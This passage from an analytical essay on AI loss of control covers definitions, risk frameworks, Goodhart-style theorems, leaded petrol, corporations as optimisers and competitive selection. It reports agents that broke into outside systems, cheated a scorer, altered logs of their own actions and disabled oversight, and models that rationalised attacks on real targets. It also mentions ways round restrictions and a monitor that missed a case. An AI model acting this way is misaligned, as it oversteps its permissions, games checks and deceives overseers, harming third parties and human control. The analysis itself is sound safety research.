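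Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents might lead to a ban anyway. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and nobody has banned either. A ban would also have to last for thousands of years, and no accident has ever held back a technology for that long.

In the third story, alignment, powerful AI systems have no reason to destroy us. They don't have to be benevolent. One might care only about obscure mathematics, and another might leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues call this "indifference", but it is safer than the indifference of a paperclip maximiser, which would still have a reason to take our steel. They doubt that this safer indifference would last, because if an AI system left without harming anyone, its makers would build another that stayed and did something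 useful. Companies will also train AI workers to help them beat other companies, so from the start these systems will learn goals that conflict with some people's interests.

Experiments give some support to the worry that training can instil the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. None of these systems was dangerous, but each had learned something close to what its trainers wanted, and the difference became apparent only later.

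In the fourth story, oversight, some powerful AI systems do want to destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable them. The objection is that every safety method depends on something fallible, such as an inspector or an off switch, and that small risks accumulate. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The usual reply is that better AI will also improve oversight. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it may, but they expect dangerous periods whenever AI gains a new ability before the safeguards against it are in place.

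They treat the four stories as layers of protection. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. At 90% each, the chance is one in ten thousand, and at 10% it is about 66%. These figures depend on the inputs and on how finely one divides the argument, since six layers at 50% would give less than 2%. Carlsmith's multiplication has the same weakness. Both frameworks are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for calculating a probability.

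Cappelen and colleagues use "loss of control" unusually. They would say that AI systems have taken control but humanity has survived if the systems rule the world and leave people largely free in their private lives. They count an outcome as existential only if people die out, nearly die out, or lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. By Bostrom's or Ord's definition, a permanent and benevolent AI government might still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer choose its own future.

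### Official definitions

Governments and researchers disagree about how severe a loss of control must be to count as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition described scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether scenarios in which recovery is very difficult would count, as they do under the new wording.

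That change makes the category wider than permanent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which proposes ways to respond to such events, classifies them by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. It also notes that impossible recovery need not mean extinction, because humanity might survive indefinitely in a dystopia or on the margins of a world that AI systems run.

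The European Union sets a much lower threshold. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, applies the term "loss of control" to any risk that people will become unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to last, and the code lists irreversibility as a feature that can contribute to a systemic risk, not an essential one. Stix and colleagues argue that, by this definition, losses of control may already be happening. Their example is an AI coding system that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. A low threshold makes sense in rules for companies, which have to look for problems before they become irreversible. It would be misleading in an argument about humanity's long-term future, because restoring a database is far easier than recovering from a takeover.

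Stix and colleagues try to connect the everyday cases with the extreme ones by defining three degrees:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great and containment is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but still possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

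They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of those ended in extinction. They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, derived from a threshold the US government uses for national emergencies.

Their chart plots severity against persistence, but they use the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore falls along a diagonal line, and the chart cannot show a harm that is mild but permanent, or terrible but brief. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. The classification is reasonable for deciding how to respond to a rogue AI system, but it does not cover a comfortable world in which people slowly and permanently lose their influence.

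### Active and passive loss

Loss of control is active when AI systems undermine people's efforts to oversee or correct them, for example by deceiving their supervisors or disabling a monitoring program. It is passive when people give up control themselves. They may stop checking an AI system because it is usually right, or its work may become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow. Eventually nobody could take back control.

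The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes small-scale evidence for both active and passive loss of control. In one laboratory study, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. On the passive side, participants in a 2,784-person experiment were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after they had used it to help with diagnosis for several months. Those clinicians could still do their jobs without AI, but a hospital where nobody could would have little choice but to keep using it.

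Passive loss can occur even if the AI system has no plan and is not misaligned. People could come to depend on a perfectly obedient system simply because it works well. Stix and colleagues also warn that an aligned system could malfunction after people have given it a critical job and broad permissions. Passive loss is therefore the form of loss of control that most resembles institutional erosion, and a definition that excludes it makes loss of control and institutional erosion look less alike.

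The official documents differ on this too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss of control in its chapter on the subject. It mentions passive loss in a footnote and discusses some of it under human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds in its definition of loss of control, and adds that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous AI systems.

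| Document | How hard must recovery be? | Does it include passive loss? |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | It may be easy | The wording allows it, but the causes it lists are mostly active |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Extremely costly or impossible | Not in its chapter on loss of control |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No clear path to recovery | Yes |
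| Stix and colleagues | From fairly easy to impossible, depending on the degree | They leave human disempowerment out |

### The intrusions of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for an active loss of control: an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. According to the report, published in February 2026, AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratories, but could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. Events that summer provided much better evidence about all three requirements.

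In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news site The Decoder initially reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt was working with it under contract.

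OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that the test's developers had not realised were impossible. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They expected it to check whether they had found their answers honestly, and this was the safeguard that concerned them most, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

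The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined in anyway, apparently because it would help the group find ways to cheat. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% altered those records in small ways. When agents gave a reason, it was always to deceive the automatic scorer rather than a human.

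This fits instrumental convergence fairly well. Nobody had trained the agents to value access to another company's computers, but they sought it because it seemed useful for getting a good score. More surprisingly, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the test, and several crashed or ended their runs while gathering information for the others. In the theory, self-preservation is only a means to an end, so an agent may sacrifice itself if others will carry on with the same project. Someone who looked only for agents that protect themselves could therefore miss a dangerous group whose members do not.

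Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided this explanation was too generous. The models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more often that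 it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

One of the other models stopped as soon as it realised that it was attacking a real system, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Another identified its target as a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, and it attacked much less often after researchers added clues that it did not have permission. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not predict real-world behaviour.

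### How much can a recoverable incident show?

The intrusions were losses of control by the European definition, because people could not reliably direct the agents. They do not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and Anthropic's models had stopped by the time their runs ended. The incidents were deviations in Stix and colleagues' terms, unless the damage was enormous.

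These incidents are still strong evidence that an AI system might undermine human control without being designed to. Some sceptics doubt this, though they accept that a system could be capable of it. OpenAI and Anthropic asked their agents to attack computer systems as an exercise and ran the tests without the usual safeguards, but neither company asked for an attack on outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

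The incidents are weaker evidence about permanent loss of control. Every agent was pursuing a narrow goal that ended with the test, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have had no reason to stop after a good score. Wijk and colleagues found a coordinated effort to cheat, but no plan to take control. A takeover would also require AI systems to survive after people had cut off their access, and to withstand governments and companies trying to stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly distinguishes evidence that AI systems have particular abilities from evidence that they could combine those abilities to cause a full loss of control.

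The recovery offers little reassurance, because people regained control only through the agents' dependence on access that people could remove. A more capable system might prepare for losing that access. The published evidence is also incomplete. OpenAI set the scope of the METR investigation, which did not cover a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

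The investigations themselves had a milder problem of the passive kind. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long records, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records that an earlier scan had flagged. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation was persuasive. People remained in charge of both investigations, but they could not have checked everything without help from the kind of system they were investigating.

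These incidents might still make a permanent loss of control less likely if they led to a ban or a slowdown. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to have that effect when it is large, when an AI system clearly caused it, and when no simple adjustment would have prevented it. AI systems clearly caused these intrusions, but the damage was limited, and Anthropic believes its own four would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Companies can repair their test environments and carry on. Anthropic says this is not enough, because its models should behave well even when other protections fail, and it supports a coordinated and verifiable way to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

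## Why would an institution's narrow goal harm human welfare?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a good test score, and the harm to an outside company was a by-product. Human institutions can do harm in the same way. A firm that pursues profit has a reason to sacrifice anything its accounts leave out, such as clean air or its neighbours' sleep, whenever doing so makes money. The amount of harm depends on what the firm sacrifices and how soon somebody can make it stop.

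The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. A measure is usually informative because the ordinary ways of improving it also do people some good. Suppose a health ministry ranks emergency departments by how long patients wait after they come through the door. A hospital can improve its figure by hiring nurses, or by keeping patients in the ambulance outside so that the clock starts later. The second method is cheaper, and the harder the ministry pushes for shorter waits, the more hospitals will discover it.

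Goodhart's law is about information, so it does not show whether patients are worse off than before the ministry set a target, since the hospital may also have hired some nurses. To show that people lose overall, we need an argument about what happens to the things the target omits.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make such an argument with a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. A robot changes the world on the person's behalf, but its goal includes only some of these features. It keeps raising its score on that goal until it gets as close as it can to the maximum.

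Their first theorem is that if the world eventually settles down, every feature missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that counts, so the world would not have settled yet. The robot lowers the omitted features because doing so frees resources without setting back its goal, not because it is designed to harm them.

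This might still be acceptable if the lowest possible level isn't very low. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is not acceptable, because the person's welfare eventually drops below any given level, whichever features the goal includes. Roughly, the first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of a good thing matters less than the one before or takes more resources to produce, which is true of most things people want.

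The paper's illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community, but wellbeing is very hard to measure, so they tell the system to pursue the first two. Total welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The fall is not a catastrophe, though, because under the example's formula the best mix of the four scores 20 and putting everything into the two measured ones still scores about 14. The theorem's unlimited losses occur only when something people care about can get worse without limit.

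When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) reviewed the paper, one concern was how far its results apply to real settings. That doubt is reasonable, because no company fully maximises anything and real goals change every few years.

But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposed remedy is also to change the goal. If the person regularly checks on the robot and rewrites its goal to cover whatever now matters most, each round can leave the person better off. This is guaranteed only if the robot does not waste what it takes from the features its goal omits, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and does not interfere with the rewriting. For a company, the equivalent of a rewritten goal is a new law or tax that makes it pay for something it used to ignore, and the equivalent of interference is lobbying.

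A goal that includes the right things may still cause harm if their weights are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching a final goal and, by mistake, a small one for reaching a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward, so its average reward is higher if it stays on the stepping stone forever. Similarly, if a medical charity gave its managers a huge bonus for curing a disease and a small annual bonus based on the size of its endowment, they might earn more by leaving the money unspent. Profit is a stepping stone of this kind for anyone who thinks companies exist to make useful things.

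### When is the loss ruinous?

Suppose a society has 100 units of effort to divide between output, *y*, and safety, *s*, and an institution that counts only output gradually takes over the decision. Whether the resulting loss is annoying or ruinous depends on how output and safety combine to make people's lives go well. Welfare might be √*y* + √*s*, so that plenty of one can partly make up for a lack of the other, or √(*y* × *s*), so that each is useless without the other.

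| Output | Safety | Welfare if output can replace safety | Welfare if both are essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In both columns, a society that begins with too little output gains at first from an institution that pursues only output. Early success is therefore poor evidence that the goal is safe to pursue without limit. The columns diverge after the midpoint. A society that ignores safety completely loses 29% of its welfare if output can replace safety, and all of it if both are essential.

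Growth can repair the first kind of loss. If pursuing only output doubled the total from 100 units to 200, welfare in the first case would return to 14.1 even with no safety, but in the second case it would stay at zero however large the economy became. A legal minimum for safety would help a great deal in both cases. In the second, reserving only 10 of the original 100 units for safety would keep welfare at 30.

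The harm also depends on whether the institution's goal competes for resources with what it leaves out. If safety required no resources and stayed at 50 while idle resources raised output from 50 to 100, welfare would rise in both cases, to about 17.1 and 70.7. A bakery chain that pursues only profit has no reason to stop people playing chess. So a narrow goal ruins people only if it leaves out something essential, and only if that thing uses resources the institution could use for something else.

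The second condition can become true as an optimiser becomes more powerful. The bakery chain leaves chess players alone because it has no use for their pieces or spare time, but a much more capable optimiser might find a use for both.

### Could anyone test the extreme case?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, take this thought to its limit. They define an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, which holds that almost any goal would wipe out humanity if something pursued it to the extreme. They do not say whether they believe it. They set out the argument for it as follows:

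1. Any attempt to write down human values will be imperfect, because ideas like "happy" or "alive" are hard to pin down in terms of physics.
2. By instrumental convergence, a flawed goal gives its pursuer a reason to take the world apart for resources.
3. People depend on their bodies and surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them.
4. Restrictions would not hold against a sufficiently powerful agent.

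The fourth step uses the example of a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot without that restriction, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. It could also work through other powerful optimisers, including governments and organisations.

They then list what a scientific model would need to test this argument. It must not take concepts like "help" and "harm" as given, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. It must also allow nearly everything in it to be dismantled, include human extinction as a possible outcome, and include at least one of the ways around restrictions. Each requirement makes the mathematics harder. The alternative is to experiment, which might mean building the dangerous system. They conclude that AI-caused extinction could be invisible to current scientific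 methods whether or not the danger is real.

The example with 100 units fails their test because safety is a basic ingredient in it and nothing in it represents people, let alone their extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has the first of these faults too. Both can show how a neglected good declines, but we can't learn from either whether a real optimiser would go on to kill everyone.

"Invisible" is too strong a word for the separate steps. Kovarik and colleagues accept that studying them one at a time could be useful, and the fourth step has already produced evidence, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. Researchers in other fields also study the parts when the full experiment is unthinkable. Nobody can start a nuclear war to see what it does to the climate, but researchers can measure the smoke from burning cities and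 the cooling after volcanic eruptions. They can't watch all the parts interact at full scale, and the claim about AI does hold at that scale. But if researchers can't detect the danger, they can't rule it out either.

They expect dangers from whole systems, as opposed to single agents, to be just as hard to demonstrate formally. But institutions have pursued narrow goals for centuries and left records that researchers can study.

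### Lead in petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, a fault that wasted fuel and damaged the engine. The company's researchers knew that ethanol also worked, but anyone could make ethanol, while a patented additive could earn the company a steady income. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison.

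An early warning came in 1924, when the additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and put dozens more in hospital. The makers suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further study, and sales resumed in 1926. The industry itself paid for most of that study over the next four decades. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural.

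The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Lead also damages children's brains, and Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans then living had been exposed to harmful levels in early childhood.

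Nobody at General Motors was trying to lower children's intelligence. Drivers paid for smooth engines, but the lead harmed people who were not party to the sale, and the company's accounts did not include that harm. Children's health was missing from the company's goal, like the omitted feature in the theorem.

The correction also followed the theorem. Governments changed the companies' goal by banning lead, and the companies went on making money from unleaded fuel. But the American ban came 72 years after the deaths in New Jersey, partly because the industry had so much influence over the evidence that would have justified acting sooner. Luck also helped, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that manufacturers were fitting to new American cars in the 1970s to reduce other kinds of pollution, so those cars needed unleaded petrol.

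People who trust society to correct its institutions can point out that it did so here, worldwide, while car ownership kept growing. Pessimists can reply that the correction took about a century, even though people already knew the substance was poisonous. That would have been too slow if the harm had been irreversible and had affected something essential.

Governments can also harm people by pursuing a narrow goal. Soviet planners had no shareholders, but to meet cotton targets they diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, which has since lost most of its water.

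### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some writers think cases like these show that dangerous artificial intelligence arrived long ago. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross describes corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain allowed anyone to register a company for a fee. They are legal persons with goals. Their human parts are replaceable, like the cells in a body, and a chief executive who damages the company has to be replaced. Whether a company's stated purpose is to provide beer or life insurance, it also has to bring in revenue to survive, and Stross compares this hidden goal to that of a paperclip maximiser.

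His main example is the car industry. He argues that it has to be considered together with oil, road building and insurance, because these industries jointly reshape their surroundings to their own advantage. They have brought about jaywalking laws, suburbs that people can't cross on foot, and politicians with shares in motorway construction. He puts the deaths at about 1.25 million a year.

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* in BuzzFeed the same month. The essay starts from Elon Musk's story of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang asks why a machine that clever would never consider whether this was a good idea. He calls the missing ability insight, and says that we are already surrounded by machines that lack it, namely corporations. The people who run them may have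 insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He thinks technology billionaires imagine AI as ruthless because they built their own companies ruthlessly. He is more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepts much of the comparison between corporations and future AIs. Both are non-human optimisers, and both can know what people value without acting on it. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, he writes, but the company has no incentive to do anything about it. He rejects the inference that fear of AI must therefore be a kind of projection. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argues, but that doesn't prove we will never build one.

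Alexander is right that bad behaviour by companies is no evidence that computers will behave well. But his post offers little direct argument that AI is dangerous, and several of his readers complained that Chiang was really writing about capitalism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, makes the more detailed case against the comparison. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article for the reference site Arbital, he goes through the abilities that would make an AI dangerous and considers which of them companies have. Companies are superhuman at work they can divide up. Boeing, for example, designs better airliners than any of its engineers could alone. But many tasks can't be divided. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have found its best Go player, but it would not have beaten the world champion. The chess champion Garry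 Kasparov won a game against a large crowd that voted on its moves. Corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, so a company's strategy is often worse than what its cleverest employee could have devised. Companies also think no faster than their staff and rarely improve their own methods of reasoning.

Stross and Chiang are mostly describing what companies optimise for, while Yudkowsky is mostly describing how powerfully they can optimise. A firm can be a real but weak optimiser, and the history of leaded petrol suggests that even a weak one can do enormous harm when what it neglects is hard to see. An existential catastrophe would require a far more powerful optimiser or far less resistance to it.

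### What restrains a firm

The Arbital article also describes what restrains companies from doing such harm. Tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world, it says, but even their employees would object to being turned into paperclips. A company rarely acts against the personal interests of all its executives, workers and shareholders at once. The law also applies to individuals, so an executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison. If a company managed to murder a rival's chief executive, most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't taken the risk. A company also has to contend with customers, suppliers, governments, public opinion and other companies of similar size, all made up of people about as clever and as fast as its own staff. Companies are also badly coordinated, with departments that pursue conflicting aims and managers who are often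 lazy.

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on what AIs could do as a group. A firm cannot clone its best engineer today, and training a replacement takes years. It could make as many copies of an AI engineer as it could afford, all with the same skill and judgement. The copies could share what they learn without losing information, as people do when they write memos to one another. An AI chief executive could follow every project in detail, which no human can do.

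These are nearly the same differences that Yudkowsky lists between a company and a paperclip maximiser. He says a paperclip maximiser could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, think much faster than people and improve its own workings. His argument that companies are not superintelligences therefore depends on companies being made of people, and less of it applies as AI replaces more of a company.

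| Restraint | How it works today | What full automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience of staff | People refuse, resign or talk to journalists | Any scruples come from training, and every copy has the same ones |
| Poor coordination | Harmful plans stall or leak | Copies share knowledge and follow one plan |
| Personal liability | Executives fear prison | Fewer people are involved, though owners remain liable |
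| Customers | They can buy elsewhere | Little, while people still have money to spend |
| Other institutions | Governments and rivals are as fast and clever | Little, if they automate at a similar pace |

Not all of these changes are for the worse, and better coordination is dangerous mainly when it serves a bad goal. In some industries, human conscience has often failed to prevent harm, as when generations of decent people sold cigarettes and leaded petrol. An AI workforce that reliably refused to break the law would be an improvement, and one that kept complete records would be easier to audit. Patel also expects even a very well-coordinated firm to need correction from the market, because its internal plans can drift from what customers will pay for.

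Much therefore depends on whether AI workers would keep their scruples when their employer's success depended on losing them.

### Training AI to win customers and votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to do well in three simulated contests. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products in the first, campaign statements for real candidates in the second, and social media posts about real news stories in the third. Each contest used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

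For every item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who explained what they thought of each message and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Its instructions throughout were to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared the messages with the source material and flagged bad behaviour.

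After the second kind of training, the models beat their untrained versions in all three contests, winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of the time. The table shows the share of messages flagged before and after training.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
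| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures got worse. In one case, the trained model described a watch cover as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, its post about a bombing in Pakistan raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Nobody had asked the model to invent details, but they either helped it win or appeared alongside other features that did.

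The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than these numbers do. It reports a rise of 188.6% in social media disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, and leaves out Llama's decrease. It also sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. In the version that produced the 14%, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about one more in every 300. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better.

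The direction is still worrying because the theorem would predict it. The goal included winning but not honesty, and training did nothing to reinforce the instruction to be honest. The gains also extended from simulated shoppers to real people. When El and Zou showed people 925 pairs of sales pitches, participants chose the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time.

The simulation leaves out nearly everything that restrains a real seller. The audience could not return a watch cover that turned out to be made of a different material than advertised, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou note that some of these pitches could be illegal in the United States. The experiment therefore measures the pressure toward dishonesty without these restraints. It suggests that an instruction to be truthful is a weak restraint when success depends on something else, at least for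 small models. It does not show how much more dishonest the models would become with more training, or how much of the dishonesty would survive in a market where liars lose customers.

### The long rise in living standards

People are much better off after two centuries of profit-seeking institutions, and anyone who argues that these institutions damage human welfare has to explain that improvement. Stross himself notes that for most of history economic growth was limited to about 0.1% a year. At that rate, incomes take roughly 700 years to double. Global life expectancy was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is now over 70. In 1820 about three quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, compared with about one in ten today.

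Governments deserve much of the credit for sewers, vaccination campaigns and public schools, and some of the worst factory conditions ended because workers organised against their employers. But firms made and sold most of the goods, usually to make money. For most products, profit has been a good proxy for human welfare. A customer who buys bread is normally better off for having it, and knows whether it was any good.

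This record is strong evidence against the idea that a narrow goal is always ruinous. For example, life expectancy doubled during the same century in which cars ran on leaded petrol. The record also fits the arithmetic, because growth can more than make up for what its pursuit neglects when one good can partly replace another.

The record of two centuries of economic growth is weaker evidence about goods that nothing can replace. Essentials such as a breathable atmosphere and governments that can still pass laws have so far survived well enough for people to correct the worst mistakes, but that doesn't show they would survive a stronger optimiser. Firms also needed human staff and customers throughout that period, and in an automated economy they might not.

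## Can competition force out concern for welfare?

An institution whose owners care about people may still neglect them if looking after them costs money that its rivals don't spend. In 1863 the owners of 26 potteries in Staffordshire, including the Wedgwood firm, asked for a law to limit children's working hours in their own industry. They said they deplored the long hours but that no agreement among manufacturers could end them. Karl Marx cited the petition in *Capital* to show that competition left even a well-meaning employer little choice. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries in 1864.

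The potters' complaint is a version of the selection argument. Institutions that spend less on welfare have more to invest, so they grow faster and eventually control most of the resources. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without any individual institution becoming worse. In practice, many institutions will also copy a successful rival or drop an expensive principle before it ruins them. A population of fairly ordinary firms could therefore come to be dominated by hyper-optimisers.

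### A difference of one percentage point

Suppose two groups of firms each begin with half of an economy. The frugal firms grow at 5% a year. The generous firms grow at 4%, because they spend some of their profits on welfare and get nothing back for it. After *t* years, the generous firms' share of the economy is

1.04ᵗ ÷ (1.04ᵗ + 1.05ᵗ)

| Years | Generous firms' share | Their size compared with the start |
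|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 38.3% | 7 times |
| 100 | 27.7% | 51 times |
| 200 | 12.9% | 2,551 times |
| 500 | 0.8% | 329 million times |

The last column matters because the generous firms never shrink. After a century they are about 50 times their original size, and their spending on welfare has grown by the same factor. Their falling share does harm only where relative size affects the outcome, as in bidding for land, lobbying a government or fighting a war.

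Competitiveness would matter more once growth stopped, as it eventually would have to. By year 500 the frugal firms would be 39 billion times their original size, which no planet could support. In an economy that can't expand, one firm's gain is another's loss, so a less competitive firm may actually disappear.

A law that made every firm spend the same amount on welfare would remove the effect. Both groups would grow at 4%, and each would keep half of the economy indefinitely. After 100 years the whole economy would be about 45% smaller than without the law, though people might well prefer to have the law.

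The law would also have to catch firms that evade it. If firms making up 1% of the economy evaded it and grew at 5% a year while the rest grew at 4%, they would need about 480 years to reach half of the economy, which gives regulators plenty of time. If AI raised the two growth rates to 50% and 40%, they would need 67 years. Without any law, the generous firms would fall from half of the economy to 28% in 14 years at these faster rates, compared with 100 years at the slower ones.

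### Minds, rats and coffee

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom applied the selection argument to minds. Biological evolution is too slow to matter much compared with technological change, but digital minds could copy themselves quickly, and the kinds that earned the most could pay for the most copies.

Much of what people enjoy, such as art, humour and dancing, might then be a handicap because it takes time and energy. These activities may have survived so far partly because they are hard to fake, and so show possible partners and allies that a person is healthy or talented. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort would have less reason to do them. Minds might also hand over one mental task after another to specialised software until nobody conscious was left. Bostrom imagines the result as a technologically advanced society, with structures more intricate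 and intelligent than anything today, that contains no being whose welfare matters.

His remedy is to control evolution, which he thinks may require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The growth example suggests that timing would matter, because the generous firms could probably push through a law while they held half of the economy but would find it much harder with 13%.

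Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the argument to almost every kind of competition. In one of its examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food, and some of them make art. As the island fills up, a sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Fewer of its members than of the artists die in each generation, until no artists are left. The same happens to rats who limit their families or try to conserve the island's dwindling supply of nuts.

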